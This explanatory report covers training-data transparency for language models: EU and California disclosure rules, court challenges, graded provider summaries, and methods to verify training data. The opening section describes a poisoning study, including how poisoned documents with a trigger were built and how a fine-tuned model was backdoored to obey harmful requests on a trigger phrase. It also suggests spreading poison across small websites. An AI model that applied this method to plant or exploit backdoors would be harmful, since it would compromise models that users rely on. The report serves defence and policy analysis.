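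Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish whenever their input contained a trigger. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training data and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

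Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. In an experiment closer to misuse, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmless tasks, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase and were paired with harmful answers. The resulting model refused harmful requests as usual but complied when a request contained the trigger, so anyone who knew the phrase could jailbreak it. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

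An outsider can add text to pretraining data by publishing web pages. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in the copies that developers use. Fine-tuning data is harder for outsiders to get into, but much of it comes from contractors like those on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, and an attacker could be one of them.

The study doesn't show that anyone can backdoor a finished product with 250 web pages. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. More complicated behaviour may require more documents, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. A developer's quality filter might also remove pages of random tokens, though it would be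 less likely to catch poison written in ordinary prose.

### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the fields for this summary.

| Field | What the provider must enter |
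|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, EU release date, and any existing model that it modifies |
| Size and type | One of three broad ranges each for text, images, audio and video, with a general description |
| Dates and languages | The latest collection date and the languages covered |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
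| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Crawled websites | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, the types of site, and the main domains |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on it, and which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it |
| Other sources | A description of anything else, such as scanned books or data labelled by people |
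| Opt-outs | How the provider respected website owners who refused to let their content be mined |
| Illegal content | A general description of how the provider avoided or removed it |

The "main domains" are the 10% of domains that supplied the most content. Small companies can list 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. A provider with 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a dataset of 290 billion tokens unnamed, which is more text than the largest models in the poisoning study trained on.

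These thresholds make the summary nearly useless for finding poisoned documents. An attacker could spread 250 of them over 250 small websites, none of which would appear on the list. A list of main domains would still show whether much of the training data came from sites that anyone can edit.

The form's filtering field covers only content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Virology papers are legal, so a provider can fill in the whole form without mentioning whether it removed them. Providers also don't have to reveal what share of their data is synthetic or the exact mix of sources. The Commission left out these details to protect trade secrets.

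### California's twelve topics

California's law, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics fall into three groups of four:

- The data itself: its sources or owners, the number of data points, their types, and how the datasets serve the system's purpose.
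- Rights: whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information.
- Handling: any cleaning or processing, the collection period, the dates when the developer first used the data, and any use of synthetic data.

California's topic of cleaning and processing is broader than the EU's field on illegal content, so it could cover the removal of virology papers. But California has no standard form, and a developer may try to address a topic in one vague sentence.

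### Enforcement and court challenges

The EU duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the AI Act in 2026, did not change these dates, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA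 de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The Commission says the AI Office will check whether providers have filled in the template correctly, not whether a model trained on a particular work. Readers of these summaries need a trusted party to verify them, and the office could become that party because it can demand information that the public never sees.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general three days before the state's training data law, AB 2013, took effect. It argued that datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law unconstitutionally compels speech and is too vague.

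On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not declare the law constitutional. xAI appealed. In July, California's attorney general told the appeals court that the disclosures are ordinary commercial speech because they help consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). CAIDP, which supports the law, said that month in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that the court's opinion was due later in the year.

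The trade-secret argument is stronger against publishing a full list of sources and their proportions than against publishing a high-level summary, which gives competitors little to copy. Secrecy also has a security benefit, since a published list could show attackers where to plant documents, but this benefit is small for sources they would guess anyway, such as Wikipedia.

### A detailed report and a thin one

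Two summaries from summer 2026 show how differently providers fill in the EU template. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, an open model developed by Swiss public institutions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared the day before the model's release in the EU.

| Field | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
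|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 17 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | 18, each with a licence and description | Common Crawl, with no version |
| Private datasets | None | Yes, unnamed, from "a diverse set of domains" |
| Crawled websites | "Yes", without details | GPTBot crawler, with types of site but no domains |
| User data | None | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
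| Synthetic data | "Yes", without details | From GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed models |
| Illegal content | A toxicity classifier, with a link to its training data | Measures that "may include" filters and keyword rules |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that grows with each new crawl, so a reader can't work out which pages OpenAI used without knowing the version. The phrase "may include" leaves open whether OpenAI used any of the listed measures on Astra's data.

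OpenAI answers "no" when asked whether it trained Astra on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" when asked about interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT. Both answers can be true, since the public hadn't used Astra before its release. But a parent who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that Astra wasn't trained on ChatGPT conversations.

The Apertus developers explain their filtering in much more detail. They removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawlers by January 2025, including pages crawled as far back as 2013. They also published code for preparing the data. But in the version of their summary archived by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, they tick "yes" for crawlers and synthetic data without naming the crawlers or models they used.

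The extra detail also makes mistakes easier to find. The Apertus developers say they excluded data with "sharealike" licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to share the result on the same terms. Yet they list a speech dataset, People's Speech, under both a sharealike licence and a more permissive one. They may have used only the permissive part, as they say they did for two other datasets, but they don't say so here. Astra's summary names no licences, so readers couldn't find this kind of inconsistency in it.

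### How the published reports score

The threat of enforcement seems to have increased the number of summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, including some from all six companies. It also listed 46 models for which the lab believed the law required a summary but couldn't find one.

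The lab grades each summary on up to 242 criteria, such as whether the provider names its crawlers. Each criterion is scored 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted by importance. The lab averages the results into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

Apertus 1.5 got B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. Astra got C+ and D+, and Claude Fable 5 got C and D+. Astra's transparency grade is only two steps below Apertus's, partly because a quarter of the grade depends on the document's format and general information, which are easy to get right.

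In August the lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, according to its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them almost by accident. The lab can grade only what a provider has written and has no access to the training data of closed models, so a false summary could get a high grade if it were clear and complete.

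*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates companies on a wider range of subjects, including training data. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer also did well. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. A high score doesn't guarantee compliance with the EU rules, since the Dublin tracker lists several IBM and Writer models as missing summaries.

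Even a developer that reports its sources honestly may repeat other people's errors. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. Such errors can arise when someone combines several datasets and gives the collection a single label. GigaSpeech, one of the speech datasets in the Apertus summary, contains recordings from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube. Its Apache 2.0 licence alone doesn't show whether the people who made the recordings agreed to those terms.

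### Searching the training data

Users can check a report best when the developer publishes the training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. Its tool OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds long, distinctive passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. Within seconds, it shows the documents that contain them.

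A parent could use such a tool to see whether a strange claim in an answer also appears on a website in the training data. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same thing from other pages. The tool also misses documents that make the same point in different words.

Open training data makes poisoned documents easier to find, but only for someone who knows what to look for. At 1,680 tokens per document, the 260 billion tokens in the poisoning study would be about 155 million documents. A researcher who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones, while one who searched for the trigger phrase would find all 250.

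Anyone can download an open dataset and search it to verify its contents. It is harder to check whether the developer trained the model on exactly that dataset. A sceptic could repeat the training with the published code, but few people have enough computing power to train a large model. Most users therefore rely on the developer's word, or on researchers who have tested parts of the process.

### Testing for a single text

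When the data is secret, an outsider can try a membership test, which estimates whether a model was trained on a particular text. Publishers have good reason to want such a test. In a publisher's case against Google, Advocate General Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that the publisher's articles had trained the Gemini models, so he considered the questions about training hypothetical (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, November 2026). His opinion advises the EU's Court of Justice but doesn't bind it.

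The simplest membership test uses the model's loss on a text:

L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. Models tend to predict text they were trained on better, so a low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. But a model can also have a low loss on a cliché-filled article that it has never seen.

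Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several such tests in 2024 on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data was public. In most settings, the tests did barely better than guessing. Large models are usually trained on each text only a few times, which leaves little trace of it. Some earlier tests had seemed to work, but the researchers had compared old training texts with newer texts that weren't in the training data, so the tests may have detected the texts' age instead.

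Suppose a test flags 10% of the texts that a model trained on and 5% of those it didn't. A publisher checks 1,000 articles, half of which the model trained on. The test flags 50 of these and 25 of the others, so a third of the flagged articles weren't used in training. In practice, the publisher wouldn't know the 5% figure. Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das and colleagues argued in 2024 that ordinary membership tests can't prove that a model trained on a text, because nobody outside the company can measure how often the tests give false alarms.

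They proposed planting evidence in advance. A publisher could invent 1,000 random sentences, pick one at random, hide it in its web pages and keep the rest secret. After the model's release, the publisher would calculate the model's loss on each sentence. If the model never saw the pages, the hidden sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the lowest loss, so treating that result as evidence of training has a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

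When this succeeds, users can verify the result. If it fails, the developer may still have used the pages, because the model may have seen the sentence too few times to remember it. The publisher also has to plant the sentence before the crawler collects the pages, and needs token probabilities that many closed services don't provide.

If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is also strong evidence that the passage was in its training data, but failure to reproduce a text isn't evidence that the developer left it out. The Apertus developers skip about one token in 50 when they calculate the loss during training, which keeps the model from memorising long passages, so it should fail to reproduce even texts that are certainly in its data.

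### Proving which data went in

A developer that wants to keep its data secret can prove to an auditor which data it used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud described such a method in 2023, called Proof-of-Training-Data:

1. The developer commits to its dataset, the order of the examples, and the random numbers that training will use.
2. It saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.
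3. The auditor picks some intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the saved copies.
4. The auditor also measures the loss on examples that the developer says it has just used. A model briefly remembers recent examples especially well, so a loss that is too high suggests that the developer is lying.

Suppose a developer secretly used extra data in 5% of the intervals, and the auditor repeats 60 intervals chosen at random. The auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one affected interval, provided every discrepancy shows up. Small discrepancies are harder to recognise because hardware rounding makes repeated runs differ slightly. The auditor needs the data, the checkpoints and a lot of computing power, so ordinary users must rely on a trusted party to run the check.

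With hardware attestation, a secure machine could hash the dataset and the training program, run the training, and sign a statement linking both hashes to the finished weights. Users could check the signature themselves, but if the dataset is secret, they would still need an auditor to examine it, because a hash doesn't reveal what the data contains. If the dataset is public, users who trust the hardware's maker could hash it themselves and compare the result with the signed hash to verify that the model was trained on it.

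Neither OpenAI's summary for Astra nor the one for Apertus includes such a proof. Readers therefore can't verify Astra's summary until someone they trust has compared it with the data. Apertus users can at least search the published datasets.

A proof of training data also doesn't show that the data is clean. A developer that had unknowingly collected 250 poisoned documents could honestly commit to them, train on them and pass every check, because they were part of its dataset.
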